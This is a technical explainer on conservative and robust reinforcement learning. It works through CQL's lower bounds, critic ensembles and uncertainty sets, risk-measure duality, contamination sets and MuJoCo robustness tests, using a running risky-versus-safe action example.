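The bound works because D(s) is never negative. Kumar and colleagues rewrite it as Σ_a (μ − b)²/b, which is zero only when the policy matches the data. In the example, D(s) is 4 when the risky action has a 20 per cent share of the data and 0.25 when it has an 80 per cent share. The penalties accumulate over many steps. If D is 4 in every state, c is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, they lower the policy's value by 40.

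Sampling error works against the bound, because an average over few records may be too high. The full theorem says that, for every state in the data,

CQL value ≤ true value − c · (discounted sum of D) + (discounted sum of sampling-error limits)

Both sums run over the states that the policy goes on to visit. The result needs several assumptions:

- The critic is a table, so it can represent each update exactly.
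- Rewards are bounded, and every action occurs in each recorded state.
- With high probability, the error in each backup is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of records.
- The μ in the loss is the same policy whose value the critic estimates.
- The weight c is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling error.

The required c shrinks as records accumulate, and any positive c is enough when there is no sampling error. But the required c grows as the policy approaches the data collector's, because D approaches zero. When the two policies are identical, the penalty vanishes and no c can offset the sampling error.

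These conditions cover a policy that stays fixed while the critic evaluates it. A further theorem covers a policy that improves during training, provided it changes slowly between rounds. Kumar and colleagues extend the fixed-policy result to linear critics and to a class of neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks for future work.

Here, "true value" means the value in the environment that produced the data. At c = 0.1, with 20 per cent risky records, the always-risky policy has a CQL value of 6.6, a valid lower bound on its true value of 7. When the chance of the bad outcome rises to 0.25, the same policy is worth 2.5, so 6.6 is no longer a lower bound on its value.

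An earlier version of the loss leaves out the upward push. Its update is Q = y − cμ/b, which gives a lower bound on every action-value if the weight is large enough. In a table, the upward push adds the same c to every action in a state, so it makes the bound less severe but does not change the actions' ranking within one update. In the example, the choice still flips at 0.4 or 1.6 without the upward push.

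Kumar and colleagues checked the bounds on three datasets for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, comparing each critic's prediction with the return its policy achieved. CQL's predictions were too low by 43, 11 and 7. Without the upward push, they were too low by 151, 23 and 157. The other methods overestimated in every case, by as little as 4.

The conservatism also helped performance. On a dataset that mixed random and expert behaviour of the same robot, CQL scored 110.5 and the best earlier method scored 11.1. Expert performance is about 100 on this scale. On purely random data, CQL scored 10.8, slightly below the 12.0 of the best competing method. The policies ran in the same environment that produced the data, so these results concern the first threat, too little data, and not a later change in the environment.

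### The minimum of several critics

CQL estimates scarcity from how often an action appears in the data. Another approach trains several critics and estimates scarcity from how much their estimates differ. Critics that start from different random weights should reach similar estimates where the data determine the value, but their estimates may differ widely elsewhere.

The smallest such group is the pair in TD3, which uses the lower of the two estimates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced TD3 in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) after finding that overestimation also builds up when a separate policy network chooses the actions, and that the usual remedy from tasks with a few discrete actions did not work in that setting. TD3 also adds a little random noise to the next action, which keeps the values of neighbouring actions similar (*On Zero-Shot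 Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

For two critics, the minimum is their mean minus one standard deviation. If they estimate 8 and 6, the mean is 7, the standard deviation is 1 and the minimum is 6. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) notes that taking the minimum replaces overestimation with underestimation, and describes a variant that mixes the minimum with the mean. In this example, an equal mixture gives 6.5, which is the mean minus half a standard deviation.

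Offline agents need more conservatism, and one way to get it is to use more critics. SAC-N, which An and colleagues developed in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), trains N critics towards the target

r + γ [ min_i Q_i(s′,a′) + a bonus for keeping the policy random ]

where the policy supplies a′. The bonus comes from soft actor-critic, the algorithm that SAC-N extends. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the minimum lies on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean for two critics, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. N therefore controls how conservative the method is, but each extra critic adds less than the one before.

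Suppose five critics estimate the risky action's value at 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and all five estimate the safe action's value at 5. The mean for the risky action is 6.8, so an ordinary agent would take it. The minimum is 4, so a SAC-N agent takes the safe action. With only the first two critics, the minimum would be 8 and the agent would take the risky action.

A designer can also subtract k standard deviations from the mean estimate. The five estimates have a mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 1.72, so the value is 6.8 − 1.72k, and the agent chooses the safe action when k is above about 1.05. Unlike taking the minimum, this rule lets the designer adjust conservatism continuously without training more networks.

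Either rule fails if the critics are wrong in the same direction. They learn from the same records and often towards the same target, so they may all overrate an action absent from the data. In the hopping-robot tests of Kumar and colleagues, the minimum of 20 critics still overestimated the policy's return by about 24,000, 2,500 and 885,000 on the three datasets. Those figures are evidence against relying on the minimum alone, though An and colleagues later reported that their method outperformed earlier ones on various datasets. Their second algorithm, EDAC, addresses the shared errors by adding a loss term that discourages the critics from responding alike to changes in the action. It needs up to 90 per cent fewer critics than SAC-N.

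### Why the penalty fades

Disagreement among critics measures epistemic uncertainty, so it should shrink as data accumulate. The risky action's reward has a standard deviation of 9. If each of five critics learned from its own n tries of that action, their estimates would have a standard deviation of 9/√n, and the minimum of the five would average about 7 − 10.5/√n. With 27 tries each, that minimum is close to the safe action's value of 5. With 10,000 tries it is 6.9, and with a million it is 6.99, so the agent chooses the risky action.

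This is the right behaviour against the first threat, but it doesn't protect the agent if the chance of the bad outcome later rises to 0.25. After a million tries each, the spread is only 0.009, and the designer would have to subtract more than 220 times that spread to make the agent choose the safe action. An expectile backup would keep its penalty.

The fading depends on data about the action in question, and even a large dataset may contain very little of it. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a machine that passes through ten states as it wears out. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even years of records contain almost no data on running it in the later states. Critics may still disagree about those states, and the agent then remains conservative.

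Real ensembles also measure epistemic uncertainty imperfectly. Chenreddy and Delage complain that the measurements often mix it with the environment's randomness. When that happens, some of the penalty may remain even when data are plentiful, and it may accidentally protect an agent against a later change. A designer could not rely on this protection, because the ensemble's remaining disagreement does not depend on the size of the change.

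### From a box of values to smaller sets

Chenreddy and Delage also show that taking the minimum over critics has a worst-case interpretation. Their algorithm, Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic or ERSAC, collects the plausible action-values for a state into a set U(s). Each member q of the set lists one value for every action. The target uses the member that is worst for the current policy π:

r + γ [ min over q in U(s′) of Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) q(a′) + a bonus for keeping the policy random ]

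If U is a box, each action's value can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest critic estimates for that action, regardless of the other actions' values. Because the policy's probabilities are never negative, the worst member of U gives every action its lowest estimate. SAC-N uses the same minimum, and Chenreddy and Delage prove that the two methods' losses differ only by a constant that does not affect training.

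The box can contain combinations of action-values that no critic assigns. Suppose critic A estimates the values of two actions as 8 and 4, while critic B estimates them as 4 and 6. The lowest point in the box is 4 for both, so a policy that picks each action with equal probability gets a value of 4. But that policy's value is 6 under critic A and 5 under critic B. The box combines A's low estimate for the second action with B's low estimate for the first, much as a rectangular adversary in a robust MDP combines transitions from different models.

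A convex hull contains only the critics' lists of values and weighted averages of them. Its worst case for any policy is the lowest value that any single critic gives the policy as a whole, which is 5 for the coin toss. Mixing actions can also raise the worst case under the hull. A policy that takes the first action one third of the time has a value of 5.33 according to either critic, while no mixture is worth more than 4 under the box.

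An ellipsoid uses the critics' average and the way their estimates vary together. Its worst case is the policy's average value across critics minus k standard deviations of that value. For the coin toss this is 5.5 − 0.5k, or 5 at k = 1. The two actions have standard deviations of 2 and 1, so subtracting one standard deviation from each action separately would lower the coin toss's value by 1.5 instead of 0.5. The ellipsoid subtracts less because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

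The hull has no advantage over the box if the policy always takes the same action, because there is nothing to cancel and both give the same value. An ellipsoid that has to cover every critic can give a lower value than the box. If five critics value an action at 10, 7, 6, 6 and 5, the mean is 6.8 and the farthest estimate is 3.2 above it, so an ellipsoid symmetric about the mean must also reach down to 3.6, which is below every critic's estimate. Chenreddy and Delage mostly use ellipsoids that cover 90 per cent of the critics, which leaves out the most extreme ones.

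They tested the sets on two small tabular tasks and two standard control tasks, CartPole and LunarLander. To vary coverage, they collected data with cautious, neutral and risk-seeking policies, each taking a random action 10 per cent of the time. The table gives average scores for the smallest and largest datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a reference policy scores 100. The reference is the optimal policy in the tabular tasks and a policy trained with neutral risk in the control tasks.

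| Task | Recorded transitions | Minimum of critics (box) | Convex hull | 90% ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 10 per state | 84 | 86 | 90 |
| Machine replacement | 1,000 per state | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| RiverSwim | 10 per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim | 1,000 per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole | 1,000 | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| CartPole | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 69 | 74 | 97 |
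| LunarLander | 100,000 | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The choice of uncertainty set matters most when data are scarce, as expected of an epistemic penalty. With the largest datasets, the three methods score the same or nearly the same, except on LunarLander. Smaller uncertainty sets do not always score higher than the box. On machine replacement with 100 transitions per state, the box scored 97 and the 90 per cent ellipsoid 95. Chenreddy and Delage report gains over the box of up to 75 per cent in low-data tests. That roughly matches one RiverSwim setting, where the score rose from 37 to between 64 and 66, but the average score on that task's smallest datasets rose from 47 to 60, or 28 per cent.

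Even the better sets could not always make up for missing data. With 1,000 transitions on CartPole, every method scored below 80, while the policies that had collected the data averaged 90.

Instead of training many critics, ERSAC can use an epinet, a single network that takes a random vector as an extra input and produces a different list of action-values for each vector. In the simplest design, ERSAC computes the average and spread of these values directly from the network's weights, without sampling. On LunarLander, this design took 0.10 seconds per round of training, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N and 0.56 for the ellipsoid built from separate critics. Its scores were similar to those of the ellipsoid version.

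The epinet version beat SAC-N on all five Atari games tested, for example by 58 to 38 on Hero. Compared with other offline methods, it had the highest average on two games, while CQL led on two and implicit Q-learning on one, but these leads were smaller than the reported variation between the three training runs. The environment did not change after training in any of these experiments, so the gains are evidence only of better handling of scarce data.

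## Proofs about the uncertainty set a lowered value implies

Conservative methods do not require the designer to specify an uncertainty set, but many imply one. For example, taking the minimum over several critics amounts to guarding against a box of possible action-values. Mathematicians who study financial risk have proved a general result of this kind that covers several of the backups described earlier. Other proofs start from an explicit set and derive a penalty. These results show which changes in the environment a lowered value guards against, and that some explicit sets leave the agent's choices unchanged.

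### Worst-case averages

In finance, a risk measure turns an uncertain outcome into a single number. Written as a value, so that higher is better, a risk measure is coherent if it has four properties:

- Raising some of the outcomes never lowers the value.
- Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the value.
- Multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the value by that number.
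- The value of the sum of two uncertain outcomes is at least the sum of their separate values.

The last property reflects diversification, since a loss on one investment may coincide with a gain on the other.

The duality theorem, which Clavier and colleagues take from the mathematician Freddy Delbaen, identifies these measures with worst-case averages. A rule ρ is coherent exactly when there is a closed convex set 𝒬 of probability distributions such that, for every uncertain outcome X,

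ρ(X) = min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[X]

A worst-case average is easily shown to have the four properties. The last one holds because an adversary who must choose a single distribution for the whole sum cannot hurt the agent more than one who chooses the worst distribution for each part separately. The converse is harder to prove. The last two properties make ρ concave and together imply that it is the minimum of a family of weighted sums of the outcomes. The first property makes the weights non-negative and the second makes them add up to one, so they are probabilities.

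Heger's rule, which values an action by its worst possible outcome, is coherent, and its uncertainty set contains every distribution over the outcomes that can occur. The expectile is coherent at levels up to 0.5. Subtracting half a standard deviation from the mean is not coherent, because it can lower an action's value when one of the action's outcomes improves. The exponential rule lacks the third property because its choices depend on the units of the reward, but a broader theorem covers it.

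A backup that applies a coherent rule to the values of the next states is therefore a robust Bellman backup with an sa-rectangular set. If the backups are exact, a policy's computed value is a lower bound on its true value in every environment whose transitions all lie in the set.

### The set behind the expectile

Each outcome has a ratio of altered probability to nominal probability. The expectile's set contains the distributions for which the largest ratio is at most (1−τ)/τ times the smallest. Clavier and colleagues give an equivalent condition, again from Delbaen.

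Let f = (1−τ)/τ and let m be the expectile. By definition, the average excess above m equals f times the average shortfall below it. For any distribution in the set, let a be its smallest ratio. The distribution gives every excess at least a times its nominal weight and every shortfall at most fa times its nominal weight. The mean of X − m under this distribution is therefore at least a times (average excess − f × average shortfall), which is zero. So no distribution in the set has a mean below m, and the one that uses the ratio fa for every outcome below m and a for the rest has a mean of exactly m.

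In the running example, the agent's choice flips at level 5/14, where f is 1.8. The nominal odds of the bad outcome are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 1.8 gives odds of 1 to 5, or a probability of one in six. The risky action's mean is then 10 − 30/6 = 5, the same as the safe action's.

A robust MDP can produce the same flip with an uncertainty set based on total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. Raising the probability of the bad outcome from 1/10 to 1/6 moves 1/15 of the total probability. If the set allows that much probability to move among the outcomes each action already has, the risky action is again worth 5.

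The two sets agree at this point but not in general, because the expectile multiplies the odds of the bad outcome, whereas total variation adds to its probability. If the nominal chance of the bad outcome were one in a thousand, an expectile at level 5/14 would guard against a rise to about 1.8 in a thousand, and a total-variation radius of 1/15 against a rise to about 68 in a thousand. If the nominal chance were one half, the figures would be 64 and 57 per cent. Total variation would therefore suit a designer who worries about rare accidents becoming much more common.

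The expectile's uncertainty set also leaves out anything that never happens in the nominal environment. If a floor is never slippery in the simulator, reweighting the simulator's outcomes cannot make it slippery.

The size of the set determines when the lower bound holds. If the chance of the bad outcome rises to 0.25, its odds triple, so the set includes the new environment only at levels of 0.25 or below. At levels between 0.25 and 5/14, the agent makes the right choice, but its estimate is not a lower bound. At level 0.3, for example, the agent values the risky action at 3.82, but the action is worth only 2.5 in the new environment.

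### Charging the adversary for each change

A hard limit on the adversary is not the only option. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, study a version in which the adversary may choose any transition probabilities but pays a charge D that depends on how far they are from the nominal ones. The charge is added to the agent's total:

max over π of min over P̂ of E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t + γ D(P̂, P) ) ]

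Here P is the nominal model and P̂ is the model the adversary chooses. An ordinary robust MDP is the special case in which D is zero inside the uncertainty set and infinite outside it.

This soft version corresponds to convex risk measures, which must satisfy only the first two properties above and a weaker condition in place of the other two. A classical duality theorem gives each such measure a matching penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, the soft-robust problem has the same action-values and best policy as the risk-sensitive problem. For the exponential rule, the penalty is 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P̂ log(P̂/P), where λ is the rule's risk parameter.

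At λ = 0.05, the adversary in the running example raises the chance of the bad outcome from 0.1 to about 0.33. This lowers the risky action's expected reward to about 0.03 and incurs a charge of about 4.00. Their sum matches the exponential backup's value of about 4.0. At the flip, where λ is about 0.037, the adversary uses a probability of about 0.25. This is higher than the one in six needed with a hard limit because the charge makes up part of the agent's value.

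Rearranging the formula shows that, in every environment, a policy's true value is at least its soft-robust value minus the discounted penalties for the transitions it encounters. At λ = 0.05, raising the bad outcome's probability to 0.25 carries a penalty of about 1.85, so the risky action is worth at least about 2.18. Its true value is 2.5. The bound weakens gradually as the environment changes, whereas a hard set gives no guarantee once the environment leaves it. Zhang and colleagues recommend the soft version when the designer has no explicit set. But the designer still has to choose λ, and the Kullback–Leibler penalty is infinite for an outcome that never happens in the nominal environment.

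The equivalence also helps with learning. Zhang and colleagues show that following the gradient of a policy's soft-robust value requires experience from the adversary's transitions, which an agent in the nominal environment does not have. For the exponential rule, they avoid this by training a network on the average of the exponentials, which nominal samples can estimate, and then taking the logarithm. Their bound on the resulting error contains a factor that grows exponentially with λ/(1−γ), so the error may be large when a long horizon is combined with strong risk aversion.

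### From a set to a penalty

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) works in the opposite direction, starting with a robust MDP and removing the minimisation from its backup. The uncertainty sets are balls around the nominal rewards and transitions, with a separate ball for each state.

Take the rewards first. In state s the adversary can add to the list of rewards any list of changes whose length, the square root of the sum of squares, is at most α_r. The effect on the policy is the sum of the changes weighted by the policy's probabilities π_s. The most harmful list points directly against those probabilities, and it costs the agent α_r ‖π_s‖, where ‖·‖ again denotes length. The same argument for the transitions gives a cost of γ α_P ‖V‖ ‖π_s‖, where α_P is the radius for transitions and V is the list of state values. The robust backup for a policy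 is then

V(s) ← (ordinary backup) − ‖π_s‖ ( α_r + γ α_P ‖V‖ )

Researchers call such a penalty a regulariser, and this one depends on both the policy and the values, hence the name "twice regularised". A backup with the penalty takes little more time than an ordinary backup. Derman and colleagues evaluated a random policy on a five-by-five grid, both with this formula and with explicit minimisation, and obtained the same values.

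In the running example, the penalty unexpectedly favours mixing the two actions. The length ‖π_s‖ is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two actions, so mixing reduces the penalty. If only the rewards are uncertain and the actions have means of 7 and 5, the best policy always takes the risky action until α_r reaches 2. At α_r = 4 it takes the risky action 69 per cent of the time, and this share approaches one half as α_r grows further. It never falls below one half, because the penalty treats the two actions alike. The agent hedges against an unknown change, but it does not treat the action with widely varying outcomes as more dangerous.

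If the adversary instead chooses separately for each action, with the same radius for all, mixing no longer helps. Each action's value falls by the same amount, so the agent makes the same choice as it would without the penalty.

The balls also contain members that are not transition models, because the altered probabilities need not be positive or add up to one. To prove that the backup still converges and never lowers a state's value when the next states improve, Derman and colleagues have to limit α_P in two ways. It must be less than (1−γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states. With 100 states and γ = 0.99, that is about 0.001. It must also be no larger than a minimum over pairs of vectors, whose interpretation they call unclear but which works out to be the smallest transition probability from the state. This is zero whenever some next state is impossible. Most tasks have many impossible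 next states, so the proof as stated does not cover uncertain transitions in those tasks. The algorithm may still work in them, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### Entropy as robustness to reward changes

Soft actor-critic and many other algorithms add a bonus for keeping the policy random. The bonus is the policy's entropy, −Σ_a π(a) log π(a), multiplied by a positive number T called the temperature. It is usually meant to encourage exploration, but researchers have noticed that the resulting policies also tolerate some disturbances. Derman and colleagues offer an explanation by proving that a robust MDP with uncertain rewards and known transitions is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with a penalty on the policy. They also find reward sets that match several standard penalties.

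The set derived for entropy at T = 1 is strange. It contains every reward function that gives each action a at least log(1/π(a)) more than its nominal reward, so it changes with the policy and contains no reward below the nominal one.

A fixed set that includes the nominal rewards leads to the same policy. Let the adversary lower the reward of each action by Δ(a), where a negative Δ(a) raises it, on condition that the average of exp(Δ(a)/T) over the actions is at most 1. The worst choice is Δ(a) = T log(Aπ(a)), where A is the number of actions. The policy's worst-case reward is then

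Σ_a π(a) r(a) + T × entropy − T log A

The last term is the same for every policy, so in a single decision the robust agent and the entropy-regularised agent make the same choice. Under this condition, the adversary can lower one action's reward only if it raises another's. The change in the running example lowers the risky action's mean from 7 to 2.5 and leaves the safe action's at 5, so the change lies outside the set at every temperature. Allowing a larger average would bring it into the set, but this would lower only the guaranteed value and leave the policy unchanged.

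The entropy-regularised agent takes the risky action 88 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 60 per cent at T = 5. As with the ball-shaped sets, it never takes the safe action more often than the risky one.

Derman and colleagues conclude that penalties on the policy alone do not protect against uncertain dynamics. They also cite work by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine that relates entropy methods to changes in transitions as well as rewards. The extent of the protection therefore depends on which changes the uncertainty set includes.

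### Sets implied by fixed datasets

The same description applies to offline methods. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, define an uncertainty set of the plausible models that agree with the dataset on the recorded state-action pairs. A conservative agent maximises its worst-case return over this set. They argue that this covers both model-based and model-free methods, which differ only in the choice of set and in how strictly the agent guards against its worst case.

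A simple case is the in-sample backup, which ignores actions that do not appear in the data:

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max over recorded a′ of Q(s′,a′)

where r and P are estimates from the data. A robust MDP gives the same values for the recorded actions if its set treats recorded and unrecorded actions differently. For a recorded action, the set contains only the estimated reward and transitions. For an unrecorded action, the reward may be as low as −M. Suppose that normal rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that γ = 0.99. A recorded action is then worth at least −100, while an unrecorded action has a worst-case value of at most −M + 99. If M is above 199, the robust agent never takes an unrecorded action, and its backup reduces to the in-sample one. (Every state that the agent can reach must have at least one recorded action.)

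The only uncertainty in this set is about the rewards of unrecorded actions, not the transitions of recorded ones. If the data for the running example contain both actions, the set has only one member and the agent chooses the action with the higher estimate. If a small dataset contains no bad outcome, the risky action's estimate is 10, and the in-sample backup does not correct it. The backup also does not protect the agent if the bad outcome becomes more common later, however many records there are.

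Actual algorithms use similar constructions. Ni and colleagues describe MOReL, which trains several models of the environment and looks for state-action pairs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold. It treats each of these pairs as leading to a state that the agent can never leave and that carries a large penalty. MOPO subtracts a milder penalty from the reward, which is closer to the soft version of robustness.

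Guarding against the worst plausible model can also reduce an agent's return. Ni and colleagues give an example with two slot machines. The data cover only one, which pays out half the time, and their trained models disagree about ten times as much on the other. An agent with a large enough penalty for disagreement always plays the recorded machine, even when the other is much better. An agent that maximises its average return over the plausible models tries the unrecorded machine first, then settles on whichever pays more. It does slightly worse than the conservative agent when the unrecorded machine is worse, and much better when it is better.

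### Sets that leave the choice unchanged

Writing down an uncertainty set does not guarantee cautious behaviour. A common choice in robust reinforcement learning is the contamination set, which *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends as clean and straightforward to analyse. With probability 1 − R, the next state comes from the nominal model, and with probability R, the adversary chooses it. Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the resulting target for a single observed transition:

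r + γ [ (1−R) V(s′) + R min_s″ V(s″) ]

This is easy to compute, because the agent needs only the observed next state and the lowest value of any state. But *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) points out that this lowest value does not depend on the policy.

*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that a robust MDP with a contamination set has the same best policy as an ordinary MDP with a shorter horizon. The term γR min V adds the same amount to every target, so removing it does not change which action is best and leaves an ordinary backup with a discount factor of γ(1−R). The printed proof drops a factor of Rγ from the constant difference between the two value functions, but this does not affect the result. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is 100 steps. A contamination level of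 R = 0.05 reduces it to about 17 steps, and R = 0.1 to about 9.

A shorter horizon makes the agent impatient, not necessarily careful. Suppose an action earns 5 now and leads to a loss of 20 twenty steps later. At γ = 0.99 its value is about −11.4, and an ordinary agent prefers to do nothing. At R = 0.1 the discount factor is 0.891, the action is worth about 3, and the robust agent takes it. This is consistent, because a distant loss matters little when an adversary may strike at any step. But if the real environment contains no such adversary, the robust policy is worse than the ordinary one.

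We treat each outcome in the running example as a next state, with values of 10, −20 and 5, and ignore discounting. Contamination lowers the risky action's value to 7(1−R) − 20R and the safe action's value to 5(1−R) − 20R. The gap is 2(1−R), which shrinks as R grows but never changes sign. The table compares this with total-variation sets of radius ε.

| Uncertainty set | Risky action | Safe action | Choice flips at |
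|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, only outcomes the action already has | 7 − 30ε | 5 | ε = 1/15 |
| Total variation, any next state | 7 − 30ε | 5 − 25ε | ε = 0.4 |
| Contamination of both actions | 7 − 27R | 5 − 25R | never |
| Contamination of the risky action only | 7 − 27R | 5 | R = 2/27 |

Allowing the adversary to use any next state makes the agent six times slower to switch to the safe action. In the nominal environment, the safe action never leads to the state worth −20, but the adversary can now send the agent there. Both actions then lose almost the same amount, so the agent has little reason to prefer either.

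This matters at ε = 0.15, the smallest radius for which the set contains the changed environment. If the set allows only existing outcomes, the risky action is worth 2.5 and the safe one 5, so the agent correctly chooses the safe one. If the set allows any next state, the safe action's value falls to 1.25 while the risky action's stays at 2.5, so the agent chooses the risky one. Its guarantee still holds, because it receives 2.5 after the change, but it would have received 5 from the safe action, which it avoided because of a failure that does not happen. A larger set covers more environments but does not necessarily lead to a better choice in the one the agent meets.

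Contamination cancels out only if R is the same for every state and action, the adversary can reach the same worst state from everywhere, and the task never ends. If only the risky action is contaminated, as in the last row of the table, the choice flips at R = 2/27, or about 0.074. A designer who knows where the nominal model is least reliable can therefore make a contamination set useful.

How the adversary reaches the worst state also matters. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) describes contamination as equivalent to the criterion of Tessler and colleagues, in which an adversary sometimes takes over the agent's actions. Their formulas are similar, but an adversary that controls only the actions can do more harm in some states than in others. In the earlier cliff example, an agent facing this adversary switches to the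 safe path when the chance of losing control exceeds about 17 per cent. Under contamination, the agent never switches, because the adversary can throw it off the cliff from anywhere.

Tasks that can end are different because an action that ends the task has no next state for the adversary to change. Suppose the safe action in the running example gives a reward of 5 and ends the task, while the risky action leads to its two usual next states. The safe action then keeps its value of 5, and the agent switches to it at R = 2/27. If instead the risky action ends the task and the safe one leads to a next state, the risky action keeps its mean of 7 while the safe action's value falls to 5 − 25R, so the same set strengthens the preference for the risky action. In both cases contamination favours ending the task early, whether or not that is safer.

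The same problem affects any method that deducts a fixed amount at every step. The deduction doesn't change the ranking of policies if they all run for the same number of steps, but otherwise it favours those that stop sooner. If a walking robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, a deduction of more than 1 per step makes it best for the robot to fall over immediately.

The constant term disappears if there is a fail state that is worth zero and no state has a lower value. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) makes this assumption, which turns the robust backup into an ordinary one with a smaller discount factor. It recommends testing the policy with the original discount factor, since the smaller one is only meant for training.

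### A guarantee about unprecedented events

Most of these results require the designer to choose a distance, a penalty or a level. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an idealised agent that builds its uncertainty set from its own experience. The agent starts with a large class of models of the world and updates the probability of each as it learns. At every step it collects the most probable models until their total probability reaches a threshold β, and plans for the worst of them. A higher β makes the set larger and the agent more conservative.

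Such an agent would be too cautious to explore by itself, so it can hand control to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently conservative agent will not cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The designer does not need to know in advance which events to forbid.

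The proof about new events requires the class of models to include, for each kind of event, models that match everything seen so far but predict very low rewards once that event happens. Experience cannot rule out these models until the event occurs, and an agent with a large enough β keeps them in its set and avoids the event. In the running example, if the mentor always takes the safe action and nobody has yet seen the outcome worth −20, a sufficiently conservative agent would not be the first to cause it.

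The true environment must also be in the class, so the guarantee covers a change after training only if some model in the class includes that change. β must be close enough to 1 to keep very improbable models in the set, and the mentor must be available whenever the agent is unsure. The agent needs far more computing power than any real system has, because it must plan against a very large class of possible environments at every step.

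## Simulation tests of agents trained by interaction

The lower bounds proved for conservative values assume exact backups. Neural networks only approximate these backups, so researchers test conservative agents by changing the environment after training and measuring how much reward the agents lose.

Most of these tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which researchers can set the mass of each body part and the friction of the floor. Its standard tasks reward simple robots for moving forward. These robots include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the four-legged Ant and the two-dimensional HalfCheetah. The agent trains at the nominal settings for up to a few million steps. Researchers then stop the learning and measure the agent's return, here the total reward per episode, at other settings. Because the agent gathers so much experience, scarce data is less of a problem than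 in offline training, but the critic still makes errors.

### Agents that prepare to lose control

Klima and colleagues tested the κ-operator, which assumes that an attacker sometimes chooses the next action, on small grid tasks. Their agents did better than standard methods both early in learning and after convergence, and tolerated small errors in the assumed probability of an attack. The earlier cliff example suggests why such errors can be harmless. The best route there changes only when the chance of losing control crosses about 17 per cent, so if the true chance is 20 per cent, an agent that assumes 25 still takes the right route, but one that assumes 15 does not.

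Tessler and colleagues tested the same idea in MuJoCo. They started from DDPG, a predecessor of TD3 with a single critic, and added a second policy network to act as the adversary. In one version, the adversary takes over with probability α at each step. In the other, it blends its command into the agent's at every step, with weight α.

They first searched for good settings on Hopper. For each version, they tried all 60 combinations of five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, four ratios of agent updates to adversary updates and three kinds of exploration noise. They trained each combination five times with different random seeds and tested it for 100 episodes, without the adversary, at masses not used in training. The takeover version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The blending version showed no clear pattern, and small changes in its settings could change the results radically.

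Tessler and colleagues then tested each version on the other robots with one combination of settings, using α = 0.1 for both. These tests are fairer than those on Hopper, where the search for settings had already used altered masses. On most robots, both versions beat DDPG when the mass changed or when random commands replaced some of the agent's own. The takeover version did worse than DDPG on InvertedPendulum, where the agent has to balance a pole. They suggest that the settings may not have suited this task, or that a strong adversary makes it impossible to keep the pole up.

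More surprisingly, both versions usually beat DDPG even when nothing had changed. Tessler and colleagues interpret this as regularisation, but part of the gain seems to come from exploration. An adversary that sometimes takes over pushes the robot into states it would not otherwise visit, and the takeover version beat DDPG on Hopper even with no other exploration noise. When Tessler and colleagues kept the adversary in the backup but let the agent collect its data undisturbed, the blending version kept most of its advantage but the takeover version lost it, so lower action-values alone were not enough to give the takeover version its advantage.

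The gain also seems to depend on the underlying algorithm. Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, added the takeover adversary to soft actor-critic, with the same α and update ratio. The adversary lowered returns on several tasks in the unchanged environment. Their version of soft actor-critic already uses the smaller of two critics' values and rewards random behaviour, so it may gain less than DDPG from extra conservatism or exploration.

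### The expectile without randomised simulators

Clavier and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether lower values help when the environment doesn't change after training. ExpectRL replaces TD3's two critics with one critic trained on the expectile loss. At level 0.5 it is TD3 with one critic, so comparing other levels with 0.5 isolates the effect of the expectile. Over ten training runs on Ant, the average return was 1,900 with one ordinary critic, 3,650 with TD3's usual pair and 4,460 with the best expectile level. ExpectRL had the highest return on four of five robots, but on HalfCheetah it scored 10,420 and the pair of critics scored 10,910.

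The tests in changed environments used a benchmark that Tanabe and colleagues published in 2022. It varies one, two or three physical parameters for each robot and tests ten evenly spaced values of each, which gives 10, 100 or 1,000 settings. The changes are large. Walker trains with a floor friction of 0.7 and is tested at values from 0.1 to 4.0. Hopper's nominal torso mass is 3.53, but the test values run from 0.1 to 3.0, so every robot tested with a varied torso mass is lighter than the nominal one.

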